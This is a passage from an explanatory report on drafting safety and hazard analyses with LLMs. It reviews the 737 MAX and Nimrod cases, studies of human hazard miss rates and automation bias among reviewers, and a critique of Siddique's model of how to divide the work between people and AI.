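The NTSB reports that after the change in March 2016, Boeing had pilots repeat the hazard evaluation in a simulator, and the rating remained "major". The NTSB found no simulation of the faulty sensor in any of the tests behind the rating. Updating an analysis is therefore not enough if the new version keeps the old assumptions.

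The FAA had delegated much of the 737 MAX certification work to Boeing employees. An international panel found that the documents submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS, the plane's anti-stall system, as a "complete and integrated function" (Shepardson and Freed, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, 2019). The panel also concluded that the FAA could not have properly assessed the certification work Boeing proposed for MCAS, because the agency knew too little about the system and had only "limited involvement" (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019).

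The panel wrote that, with enough FAA oversight, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" (quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*). It only raised the question of whether poor communication was partly why nobody dealt with the consequences of a more aggressive MCAS.

The rules themselves made a complete review less likely. When a manufacturer changes an approved aircraft, it has to show that the changed parts, and any parts they affect, comply with the rules. The panel found that the 737 MAX's flight controls went through this process, but that the process did not adequately cover the combined effect of the changes or how pilots would cope with them. An AI tool that checks a safety analysis against every applicable rule could pass the 737 MAX for the same reason.

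### How many hazards do human teams miss?

To measure a miss rate, which accident investigations don't provide, researchers need two teams to analyse the same system separately. Companies rarely pay for the same work twice, but the British Ministry of Defence once did because two contractors were competing to supply a piece of equipment for a vehicle. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compares the two contractors' hazard lists at the midpoint and end of the competition. The teams had similar experience, worked from the same requirements and safety standard, and spent 344 and 350 hours on related safety tasks.

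| | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found by contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards found by contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Found by both | 22 | 35 |
| Found by at least one | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

Midway through, the two contractors' lists shared only 22 of 56 hazards (39%), excluding some optional features that the ministry later dropped. By the end they shared 35 of 46 (76%), but each contractor had still missed hazards that the other had found. The unmatched hazards included excessive vibration on one list and inadequate ventilation on the other, neither of which is obscure.

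Caseley and colleagues estimated the total with a method that biologists use to count animals. Midway, contractor 2 had found 22 of contractor 1's 45 hazards, or 49%. If it had also found 49% of all the hazards, then its own 33 were 49% of the total:

estimated total = (45 × 33) / 22 = 67.5

By this estimate, about 11 hazards were on neither list midway, and about one at the end. Each contractor's final list contained 85% to 88% of the estimated total.

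The method assumes that the two teams' findings are independent, and its estimate is too low if both find the easy hazards and miss the hard ones. In the earlier example of a plant with 50 hazards, the experts found 36, the LLM found 30, and 27 were on both lists. The formula estimates a total of (36 × 30) / 27 = 40 hazards. The two lists together contain 39, so the estimate implies that they missed one hazard, when they actually missed 11. Anyone who uses the overlap between an AI draft and a human analysis as proof of completeness could make this mistake.

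The comparison has other weaknesses. The contractors were designing different equipment, which explains some of the differences between their lists. Matching the entries also took judgement, since one contractor wrote "human error" where the other listed three separate hazards. A different auditor did the matching each time, which may account for part of the improvement.

The contractors agreed less about severity. They gave the same rating to 23 of the 35 shared hazards, or 66%. For two hazards, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other chose "catastrophic". Most of the large differences had a reasonable explanation, such as more toxic materials in one design. Even so, 66% is well below the roughly 90% agreement among the engineers who reviewed existing ratings for the car industry's collection.

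Other evidence is patchier. Caseley and colleagues cite experiments by Suokas in which HAZOP found 89% of the hazards it was designed to look for, but only 71% of those that appeared in accident reports. In one experiment, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, reports better results from several sites where two equally expert teams each carried out a HAZOP of the same unit. The teams' findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. The consultancy sells this kind of expertise, and it says all the conditions were good in these studies.

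Hospitals have tested FMEA against their own records. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, teams analysed a hospital trust's use of two antibiotics. They left out missed doses, the failure that staff reported most often in the trust's incident database. The teams' scores for severity and probability also did not correlate significantly with those in the database. Incident databases are themselves incomplete, so the mismatch in scores is weaker evidence against the teams than the omission of missed doses.

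In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre, working individually, first scored 34 possible failures on scales of 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. For half of the failures, their scores on at least one scale differed by more than five points. They then met and settled on a single score for each, so the finished table did not show the disagreement.

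These results suggest a more realistic standard for AI drafts than finding every hazard an expert team finds. When two competent teams have had time to revise their work, each finds roughly 85% to 95% of what the other finds. In the contractors' unfinished lists, the figures were 49% and 67%. An LLM whose first draft included 75% of an expert team's hazards would be doing about as well as another expert team partway through a project, provided the hazards it missed were no more dangerous than the ones that team missed.

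### What AI drafting inherits and what it changes

Copied text is an old problem in safety analyses. Kelly warned that when all the safety cases in a field start to look alike, their writers may be forcing new issues into an old structure. AI tools that work from fixed templates encourage this. Copied assumptions are more dangerous than copied text. An LLM that drafted the MCAS assessment from FAA guidance and Boeing's earlier analyses would probably have found the assumption that pilots would react quickly in both, and could have cited a genuine source for it.

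LLMs can also show confirmation bias. A tool instructed to support the claim that a system is safe will look for passages that support it. The applicant can counter this by instructing the tool to argue the opposite, if someone at the company wants that argument. This is easier than correcting the same bias in a company that has believed for 30 years that its aircraft is safe.

Time pressure can prevent an analysis from being done at all. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 topics for analysis and completed eight. They dropped seven because the participants had no time. Faster drafting could make some of those missing analyses possible, but it would not have helped QinetiQ, whose staff did not read the finished reports they had.

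Retrieval leaves a certifier just as dependent on the applicant, because the applicant chooses the documents the tool searches. If none of them describes MCAS as a whole, the draft probably won't either. The Nimrod safety case had this weakness without any AI, because its writers had too little input from the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a speech to the oil and gas industry, advises organisations that must outsource work not to outsource their thinking as well. The same advice applies to a company that buys a drafting tool.

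AI could improve most on the human record by working faster. Quick redrafting could have kept the regulator's documents up to date as MCAS changed, but the engineers would still have had to reconsider the assumptions.

The same speed removes a limit on length. Haddon-Cave complained that some safety cases were long so that consultants could justify their invoices and the report would land on the desk with a thud, but somebody had to pay for every page. An LLM can add pages at almost no cost. A reviewer with 40 hours has nearly five minutes per page for a 500-page safety case, but only 72 seconds per page if it grows to 2,000 pages.

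A human author can also explain a sentence. Haddon-Cave recommends asking "Why?", "Can you show me?" and "Can you prove it?", and a reviewer could have asked the person who wrote that the Nimrod's compartment had a fire suppression system which drawing it was on. An LLM will answer such a question too, but its answer is newly generated text and may not be why it wrote the sentence. The applicant's engineers can answer only for the parts they have checked. Still, being able to question human authors helped little at the Nimrod handover, where QinetiQ's representative arrived badly briefed and BAE Systems concealed how many hazards were still open.

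## Do reviewers catch errors in AI-generated work?

Asking an author to justify a sentence helps only if the reviewer suspects it is wrong. In experiments, professionals who reviewed AI output often did not suspect errors. Doctors and teachers corrected some wrong AI suggestions but accepted many others, and doctors sometimes replaced their own correct answer with an AI system's wrong one. Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment with certifiers or safety engineers, so the size of the problem in safety review is unknown.

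### Why reviewers stop checking

Checking takes time and usually finds nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI drafts, gives an example in which checking every line of a financial brief takes 27 minutes and an error that gets through costs ten hours, or 600 minutes. If q is the chance that a draft contains an error, checking everything saves time on average only when

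q × 600 > 27, or q > 4.5%

If only one draft in 100 contains an error, a reviewer who checks 50 drafts completely will spend more than 22 hours on them and have a 60% chance of finding nothing. Most people would start to skim after checking that many drafts without finding an error.

An error in a safety analysis can do harm that far outweighs ten hours of work, so full checking is worthwhile even when errors are very rare. But most of that harm falls on the people near the plant, while the reviewer spends the 27 minutes. Spot checks are a natural compromise. *Counting the Bandages* tested them with an AI model as the reviewer. The results are not evidence about human reviewers, but they show how quickly the returns from further lookups fall. One lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, three caught 48%, and catching all of them took all nine.

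A more accurate tool makes checking even less rewarding. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions, notes that automation bias increases with the software's accuracy, leaving people less able to catch the remaining errors. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes an early experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés with AI recommendations. Recruiters with lower-quality AI were less likely to accept its choice automatically.

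A better tool can still produce a safer document even if reviewers check its work less carefully. Suppose a draft has 20 errors and a reviewer catches 70% of them, leaving six. If a better tool makes only five errors and the reviewer, now less careful, catches 40% of them, three remain.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistakes people make with automated tools. An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, an AI-drafted hazard table for a cooling system might leave out a power cut that stops both pumps, and the reviewer might not notice. A commission error occurs when someone acts on wrong advice from the machine. The draft might rate a stuck valve as a minor hazard, and the reviewer might approve the rating even though the fault tree shows that a stuck valve alone stops the water.

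Omissions are harder to find. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, notes that a lawyer can check a fabricated citation against the record but can discover a missing precedent only by redoing the research. It concludes that reviewing the output cannot fulfil the lawyer's duty, even in principle. This conclusion is slightly too strong for safety analyses, because a reviewer can look up past failures of similar pumps with much less work than a new hazard analysis would take, and might well find the power cut that way.

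Reviewers still have to set aside time to look for hazards missing from an AI draft. Siddique estimates that engineers who start from such a draft spend 60% to 70% of their effort verifying its contents, and only the remainder looking for omissions. The split is an educated guess, but the reason for it is convincing: unlike a search for missing hazards, verification has a clear end and produces visible progress.

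### The flight simulator experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment on automation bias in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, 80 students flew eight short simulated flights and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions six other times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

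| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the first of these results as an alarming sign about modern cockpits. But the last row shows that students with the aid did better overall. They did much worse only when the aid failed, which is the situation a regulator has to worry about most.

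Students with the aid believed on average that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Although they underestimated the aid, they still did not look at the gauges often enough. A certifier's statement that they are sceptical of AI is therefore weak evidence that they check its work.

The students were earning course credit, so they had little at stake, but professional pilots have made the same mistakes in more realistic simulators. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, but did so in the simulator.

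Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found automation bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention. Siddique cites the review to support the claim that these lapses result from how attention works rather than mere carelessness.

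Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 studies in *Automation bias*, with a focus on health care. Heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure all affected how much people relied on the machine. According to a summary of the review, pooled results showed that wrong advice from software raised clinicians' risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so if clinicians working alone got 20 cases in 100 wrong, they would get about 25 wrong after bad advice. The effect is much smaller than the one on Skitka's students.

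### Doctors who use LLMs

The most relevant recent experiment is a randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Its 44 doctors, all from Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

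In one trial, doctors who received AI recommendations with errors in half their cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received recommendations without errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the first group did as well as the second on the cases without errors, their scores on the other cases were about 28 points lower. The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows that doctors did worse with bad recommendations than with good ones, but not whether they would have done better alone.

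In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors gave their own answer first, then saw an LLM's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

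The danger was concentrated in a small group of cases. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the LLM was wrong:

| Did any cited source seem to support the LLM's wrong answer? | Doctors who kept their own correct answer |
|---|---|
| No | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Yes | 8 of 23 (35%) |

These doctors had to judge every citation, which is more than most readers do, and a citation that seemed to fit still misled most of them. The second row resembles the earlier pump example, in which a draft might cite a successful half-load test to show that one pump is enough at full load. The numbers are small, so the true figure for the second row could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also did not randomize which answers had convincing citations, so a doctor who already found the LLM's answer persuasive may have read its sources more generously.

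Studies of experts using AI often report that wrong advice overturns a correct judgement in a reassuringly small share of assessments. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than a quarter of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, and this happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Stein gives a range of 6% to 11% from other medical studies. These percentages are much lower than the share of AI errors that reviewers miss, because the totals include cases in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong.

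In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the 23 abandoned answers were only 3% of the 736 decisions. But when the doctor was right and the LLM was wrong, the doctor deferred to the LLM in 17 of 48 cases, or 35%. Although a supplier of an AI tool would probably prefer to advertise a figure like the 3%, a certifier needs one like the 35% to decide how far to trust human review.

Some studies do not find careless reliance. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks and spent longer on them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers checked whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes. They used a program to classify notes by whether the doctor had the chatbot, and it did little better than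 chance. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in that clinic, but the trial did not measure how many errors the doctors would have caught, because the researchers did not plant any.

### Teachers, auditors and consultants

People also fail to correct mistakes that they believe another person made. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with an incorrect grade of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had graded it and others that an AI system had. Each of the five answers was already marked right or wrong, so the mistake was easy to see.

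When work that deserved an 8 had been graded three points off, teachers who thought a colleague had graded it ended up 1.39 points from the fair grade on average, correcting only a little over half of the error. Teachers who thought an AI system had graded it ended up 1.59 points away. After adjustment for other factors, the AI label increased the distance from the fair grade by 22%. When the work deserved a 2, the label made no measurable difference.

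Most of the uncorrected error occurred under both labels, so the AI label doesn't explain all of it. The AI label added to the error only when the grade was too harsh. A harsh grade is like a risk rating that is too high in a hazard analysis, which wastes money but rarely hurts anyone. It would be reassuring if certifiers, like these teachers, were no more likely to accept an overly lenient rating because it came from AI. But the comparison is loose, because the teachers' only incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity.

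Auditors resemble certifiers more closely, because they examine a company's documents and are supposed to be sceptical. The research on them describes the opposite problem, too little trust in AI-supported advice. Gies College of Business (2026) reports two experiments based on the idea that auditors discount such advice from specialists because changing skill requirements threaten their sense of competence. The researchers tested whether auditors would become more open to the advice after writing about their own professional strengths. Illinois CPA Society (2026) cites a survey in which 88% of auditors believed that AI tools could undermine professional judgement.

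This kind of resistance would not make a certifier good at finding errors, since a person who ignores all AI output also ignores its correct warnings. The auditors were deciding whether to use AI-supported advice in their own work, whereas a certifier reviews an AI-drafted hazard table submitted by an applicant, and might be either more suspicious or less suspicious than the auditors were.

The most cited study outside medicine is still an older field experiment with 758 consultants. According to Siddique, AI assistance lowered their performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The consultants used a 2023 model, so the tasks that were too hard for it are a poor guide to what current models can do.

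### How far do these results apply to certifiers?

Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation in Washington, says the direct evidence from nuclear regulation is limited because regulators have only begun to use AI in their reviews. Stein's paper is about AI that helps a regulator check an application, not AI that drafts one. In either case, people might not notice when the AI is wrong.

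Certifiers' expertise helps them catch errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the study with the clearest figures, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

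| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced readers did more than twice as well as the least experienced but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. A newer simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a much stronger protective effect of training among radiology residents, with an odds ratio of 0.09. It had only about 20 residents, so the effect could be much weaker in a larger group.

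Certifiers also have more time. The Pakistani doctors had about 12 minutes per case, while a technical review at a nuclear regulator can last months. Stein accepts that a slower pace reduces the pressure to rely on the machine, and that written justifications and several layers of review give people more chances to notice an error. But certifiers have to review hundreds or thousands of pages in that time, so they may spend less time on each claim than the doctors spent on each diagnosis. Stein also warns that reviewers may get used to a reliable tool over months or years and then lose the skills they would need to work without it, risks that an afternoon's experiment cannot measure.

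A certifier's task is harder than those in most of the experiments because some of the information needed to spot an error is missing. Skitka's students could see the correct reading on the same screen, and the Greek teachers had a marked script. A certifier may have to ask the applicant for a drawing before they can tell that a hazard table is wrong.

An AI-drafted analysis normally reaches the regulator under the name of an engineer who has reviewed it, and the certifier may not know that AI wrote any of it. In that case, the engineer is exposed to automation bias rather than the certifier, who relies on the engineer. This would be safe enough if the engineer had checked the draft thoroughly. But an error could get past both of them if the engineer skimmed the draft because the regulator would look at it later, and the certifier sampled it lightly because a qualified engineer had signed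 it.

These findings make it very likely that certifiers and safety engineers will miss some errors in AI drafts that they would have avoided in their own work, but the percentages from medicine don't apply to safety analyses.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) put 36 errors into an AI-written scientific paper and asked machine-learning researchers to find them. Everyone received the same paper and code, and one group had to work without AI tools. A regulator could easily run a similar experiment by changing some ratings and deleting some rows in an approved hazard analysis, then counting how many of these errors its reviewers find.

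### Which remedies help an individual reviewer?

A warning is the easiest remedy, and it works better when it is specific. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to imagine they were clinicians and classify tissue samples by colour with the help of a flawed AI system. Students who read that the system was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its bad suggestions than students who read the equivalent statement that it was right 80% of the time. A label on an AI-drafted hazard table should therefore state how often the tool gets a rating wrong, if that rate is known.

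In the third experiment, a general warning reduced the harm from AI help, but people who received both still made more errors than people who worked alone. The task was easy without help, which favoured those working alone. Working alone is much less attractive when a hazard analysis has a thousand rows.

Simply telling people to check seems to achieve little. In a second simulator experiment with 144 students, Skitka told some that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Out of six wrong instructions, the groups followed:

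- 3.84 when they had heard that they could check;
- 3.31 when they had heard that they must check, a difference that could be chance;
- 2.59 when they had also learned about the two kinds of error.

Training people about the errors cut commission errors by about a third. Adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction had no measurable effect. Neither did adding a second crew member, who had to solve arithmetic problems as well as watch the instruments. Nothing Skitka tried reduced omission errors. This is the most discouraging result for safety analysis, where hazards left out of the analysis matter most.

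Training has limits even for professionals, as the trial in Pakistan showed. It may work better when trainees see the automation fail instead of only hearing that it can. Stein reports that this kind of practice reduces but does not eliminate automation bias among pilots. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, however, lists exposure to failures among the remedies that have had little success. Alberdi and colleagues (2009), writing for safety engineers, argue that training and new procedures do not address every cause of what looks like over-reliance. For example, it is reasonable for a reviewer to take the silence of a usually reliable alarm as a good sign, and telling reviewers to be vigilant is unlikely to change how they interpret it.

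Evidence that accountability makes reviewers more careful is also mixed. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots in simulated flights, making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Requiring a certifier to sign a form may therefore do little if the certifier regards the signature as a formality.

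There is only weak evidence that explanations of the AI's reasoning help reviewers catch its errors, though designers favor them. Stein describes a large American study by Jabbour and colleagues in which accurate AI advice raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased advice came with an explanation, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could have been due to chance. Vicente and Matute cite other studies in which explanations increased over-reliance.

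Showing reviewers where to look has worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training each assessed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, and the researchers had again planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a rating for each case from three other LLMs, shown as a percentage and a red, amber or green light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

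The trial cannot separate the effect of the lights from that of the benchmark figure. Still, unlike a general warning, the display gives a reviewer with limited time a reason to check some rows before others. In a hazard analysis, a display of this kind cannot draw attention to missing hazards, because it only marks the rows already there.

Planting errors on purpose could help in two ways. It gives reviewers something to find, so checking is no longer almost always fruitless, and it measures how well they do. Suppose a supervisor plants ten errors in a draft, and the reviewer finds six of them along with nine genuine ones. If the genuine errors are as hard to find as the planted ones, the reviewer caught 60% of both:

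genuine errors in the draft = 9 / 0.6 = 15

About six genuine errors therefore remain, and the supervisor should send the draft back for another review. Someone must also remove the four planted errors that the reviewer missed, so that none ends up in the approved analysis. The estimate is most useful for wrong numbers and ratings. It is less useful for missing hazards, because a supervisor can only test whether reviewers notice an omission by deleting a hazard that somebody has already thought of, such as a power cut. Hazards that nobody has thought of are probably harder to find, so more than six errors could remain.

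## How should people and AI divide the analysis?

Warnings, training and planted errors are all meant to make people better at reviewing what an AI system has already written. A company can also change the order of the work, so that engineers think about the hazards before they see the AI's list. Siddique's *The Competence Shadow* uses a mathematical model to compare four ways of dividing the work. Some of the model's arithmetic is wrong and none of its inputs come from measurements, but it is still useful for working out what the choice between them depends on.

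### Four arrangements

Siddique assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85% of a system's hazards and that an AI system working alone finds 65%.

| Arrangement | Who does what | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | AI drafts the analysis and people review it | 0.68 |
| Independent | People and AI analyse the system separately, and a lead analyst merges the results | 0.88 |
| Clerical | People do the analysis, and AI formats it, fills in templates and cross-references standards | 0.84 |
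| People first | People complete an analysis, and AI then looks for gaps in it | 0.90 |

Most drafting tools put AI first, and by this estimate the result is much worse than an engineer working without AI. To see why, suppose the cooling system has 100 hazards. The AI's draft contains 65 of them, and the model assumes that the reviewer keeps them all. Working alone, the engineer would find 85% of the other 35, or about 30. Siddique argues that four things get in the way once the engineer has read the draft:

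- The draft sets the terms. If it lists failures of pumps and valves, the reviewer will think of more broken parts but perhaps not of a working sensor in the wrong place. This leaves 80% of the missing hazards within reach.
- Checking the draft takes about 70% of the reviewer's effort, which leaves 30% for finding what it omits.
- Reviewers doubt themselves when they think of a hazard that the AI did not list, and keep only 70% of these.
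- Managers see how fast the draft appeared and cut the time for the analysis by 40%, leaving 60%.

The "competence shadow" is Siddique's name for this narrowing of the engineer's thinking. Multiplying the four factors gives the share of their ability that reviewers keep, s:

s = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

If A is the share of hazards the AI finds and H is the share an engineer finds alone, then

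hazards found = A + (1 − A) × s × H = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

The reviewer therefore adds only three hazards to the AI's 65.

When people go first, they keep their full 85%. The AI could find 65% of the remaining 15%, but Siddique assumes that it loses 30% of those because the engineer's list narrows its search, and that the engineer rejects 30% of what is left:

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.90

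The clerical figure is slightly below 0.85 because there is a 3% chance that a seemingly clerical task affects the analysis, making it worse for half of the hazards. The independent figure is based on the assumption that everyone, including the AI, misses 12% of the hazards because of shared blind spots.

### Does the model hold up?

Siddique describes the values as illustrative and says the qualitative conclusions hold across a wide range of them. The most important value is s. With these detection rates, reviewers would have to keep about 67% of their ability for a reviewed AI draft to be as good as an engineer's own analysis, but Siddique assumes they keep 10%.

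Two experiments give a rough idea of the real figure. Skitka's students, described earlier, noticed 5.82 of six events on their own but only 3.56 when a computer aid failed to announce them, so they kept about 61% of their ability. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs containing 48 planted problems. Developers who started from a ChatGPT review found a median of 50% of the problems, the same as developers who started from nothing, even though ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% on average. So for every 100 problems, ChatGPT missed 58 and the developers found about 8 of those, or 14%, which is about 28% of the rate at which developers found problems alone.

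| Share of ability kept | Basis | Hazards found when AI goes first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Siddique's assumptions | 0.68 |
| 28% | Code review | 0.73 |
| 61% | Flight simulator | 0.83 |
| 67% | Break-even point | 0.85 |

The 28% figure combines a median with an average, and the problems ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too. Neither experiment involved hazard analysis, but they suggest that Siddique's penalty is too severe, and that reviewing an AI draft may be only slightly worse than working alone if reviewers have enough time.

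The comparison between arrangements is also uneven. The 0.88 for independent work assumes three people, while the 0.68 for AI first assumes one. If three people reviewed the AI's draft, each would still find about 8.6% of the hazards it had missed, and the result would be

0.65 + 0.35 × (1 − 0.914³) ≈ 0.73

This reduces the gap from 20 percentage points to 15. Most of the benefit comes from hiring two more engineers. The AI adds almost nothing, because the same formula gives 0.878 for the three people without it and 0.88 with it.

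A more serious fault is that the formula for independent work gives 0.84 for one engineer and the AI, which is less than the engineer finds alone. Merging their lists can't lose hazards unless somebody deletes them. The formula also gives 0.88 for an AI that finds every hazard, because it always subtracts 12% for shared blind spots. It is therefore a poor guide to how much an independent AI analysis would add, and probably makes this arrangement look worse than it is.

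Siddique also miscalculates the point at which putting AI first does no harm. The paper gives it as an AI detection rate of 0.74. Setting the result of the AI-first formula equal to H and solving for A gives

A = H × (1 − s) / (1 − s × H) = (0.85 × 0.899) / 0.914 ≈ 0.84

At the lower threshold of 0.74, the reviewed draft would contain only 76% of the hazards. That threshold would be correct if reviewers kept half their ability, but Siddique's own values imply that they keep a tenth. A company could cite the mistaken threshold to justify using a tool that makes its analyses worse.

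The ranking reverses above a detection rate of about 0.91, where AI first finds more hazards than people first. At 0.95, AI first finds 95% of the hazards and people first finds 92%, because when people go first, the narrowed search and the engineer's rejections remove half of what the AI could add. This contradicts Siddique's statement that a tool helps or harms "depending entirely on how it is used, not how capable it is". Nobody has reliably measured what share of hazards current models find, so a company can't tell whether its tool's rate is above 0.84 or 0.91. That share probably also differs between a standard pump system and a new reactor design.

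### Experiments on judging first

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's makes them more independent but doesn't always make them more accurate. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own. The table gives their accuracy on the findings that radiologists are most likely to agree on.

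| | AI shown from the start | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Judging before seeing the AI's advice protected the radiologists slightly from bad advice, but it also made them benefit less from good advice. Across all findings, the two groups were 91% and 90% accurate, while the AI alone was 94% accurate. Those who judged first took no longer, though the times varied so much that a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. The order made hardly any difference for findings that needed immediate care, possibly because the radiologists examined these more carefully.

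The radiologists who judged first changed their minds in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. This is a problem for the people-first arrangement, which works only if engineers accept good suggestions. The 5% figure is too low an estimate of how often they would, since nearly half of the findings this AI flagged were wrong and the radiologists were often right to ignore it. But if engineers did accept only 5% of good suggestions, instead of Siddique's 70%, the AI's contribution would fall from about five percentage points to 0.3.

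People hold on to a first answer more firmly when they are confident in it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they had the least confidence in their own, and 35.9% when they had the most. An experienced engineer who is sure that a hazard list is complete may therefore be the hardest to persuade that something is missing.

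Doctors using an LLM changed their answers much more readily than the radiologists. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% without AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that affect a patient most directly, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

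This is weaker evidence against putting people first than it looks, because GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, well above the unaided doctors. Siddique's formulas also favour AI first in that situation. With the trial's scores as inputs, they give 88% for AI first and 86% for people first, which is the same order as the trial's results and close to the actual scores. The comparison is rough, because the trial scored diagnostic reasoning, while the formulas use the share of hazards found. The doctors who saw the AI's work first did no better than the AI alone, so their review does not seem to have improved it.

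The opposite happened in breast screening, where the AI was less accurate than the radiologists. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist made the final decision on each mammogram after a first reading by either an AI system or another radiologist. The AI's first readings were 74.0% accurate and the radiologists' were 84.5% accurate. Final decisions were 80.8% accurate after an AI reading and 85.0% accurate after a human one, and they caught 85.2% and 90.7% of cancers, respectively. The AI had detected nearly as many cancers as the first radiologists but raised more false alarms, which may have made the second reader less inclined to believe it.

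Everett and colleagues also found that the AI copied the doctors. It had been instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. Yet when the doctor had answered first, the AI's independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen them. An AI system that has read an engineer's hazard table could likewise repeat the engineer's omissions, and its agreement would then look like independent confirmation that the table is complete.

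A company can avoid this by running the AI in a separate session, with the design documents but without the engineer's table, and comparing the two lists afterwards. In Siddique's people-first formula, the separate session removes the 30% loss from the narrowed search and raises the result from 0.90 to 0.92. The AI can still miss the same things as the engineer, because both rely on the same design documents.

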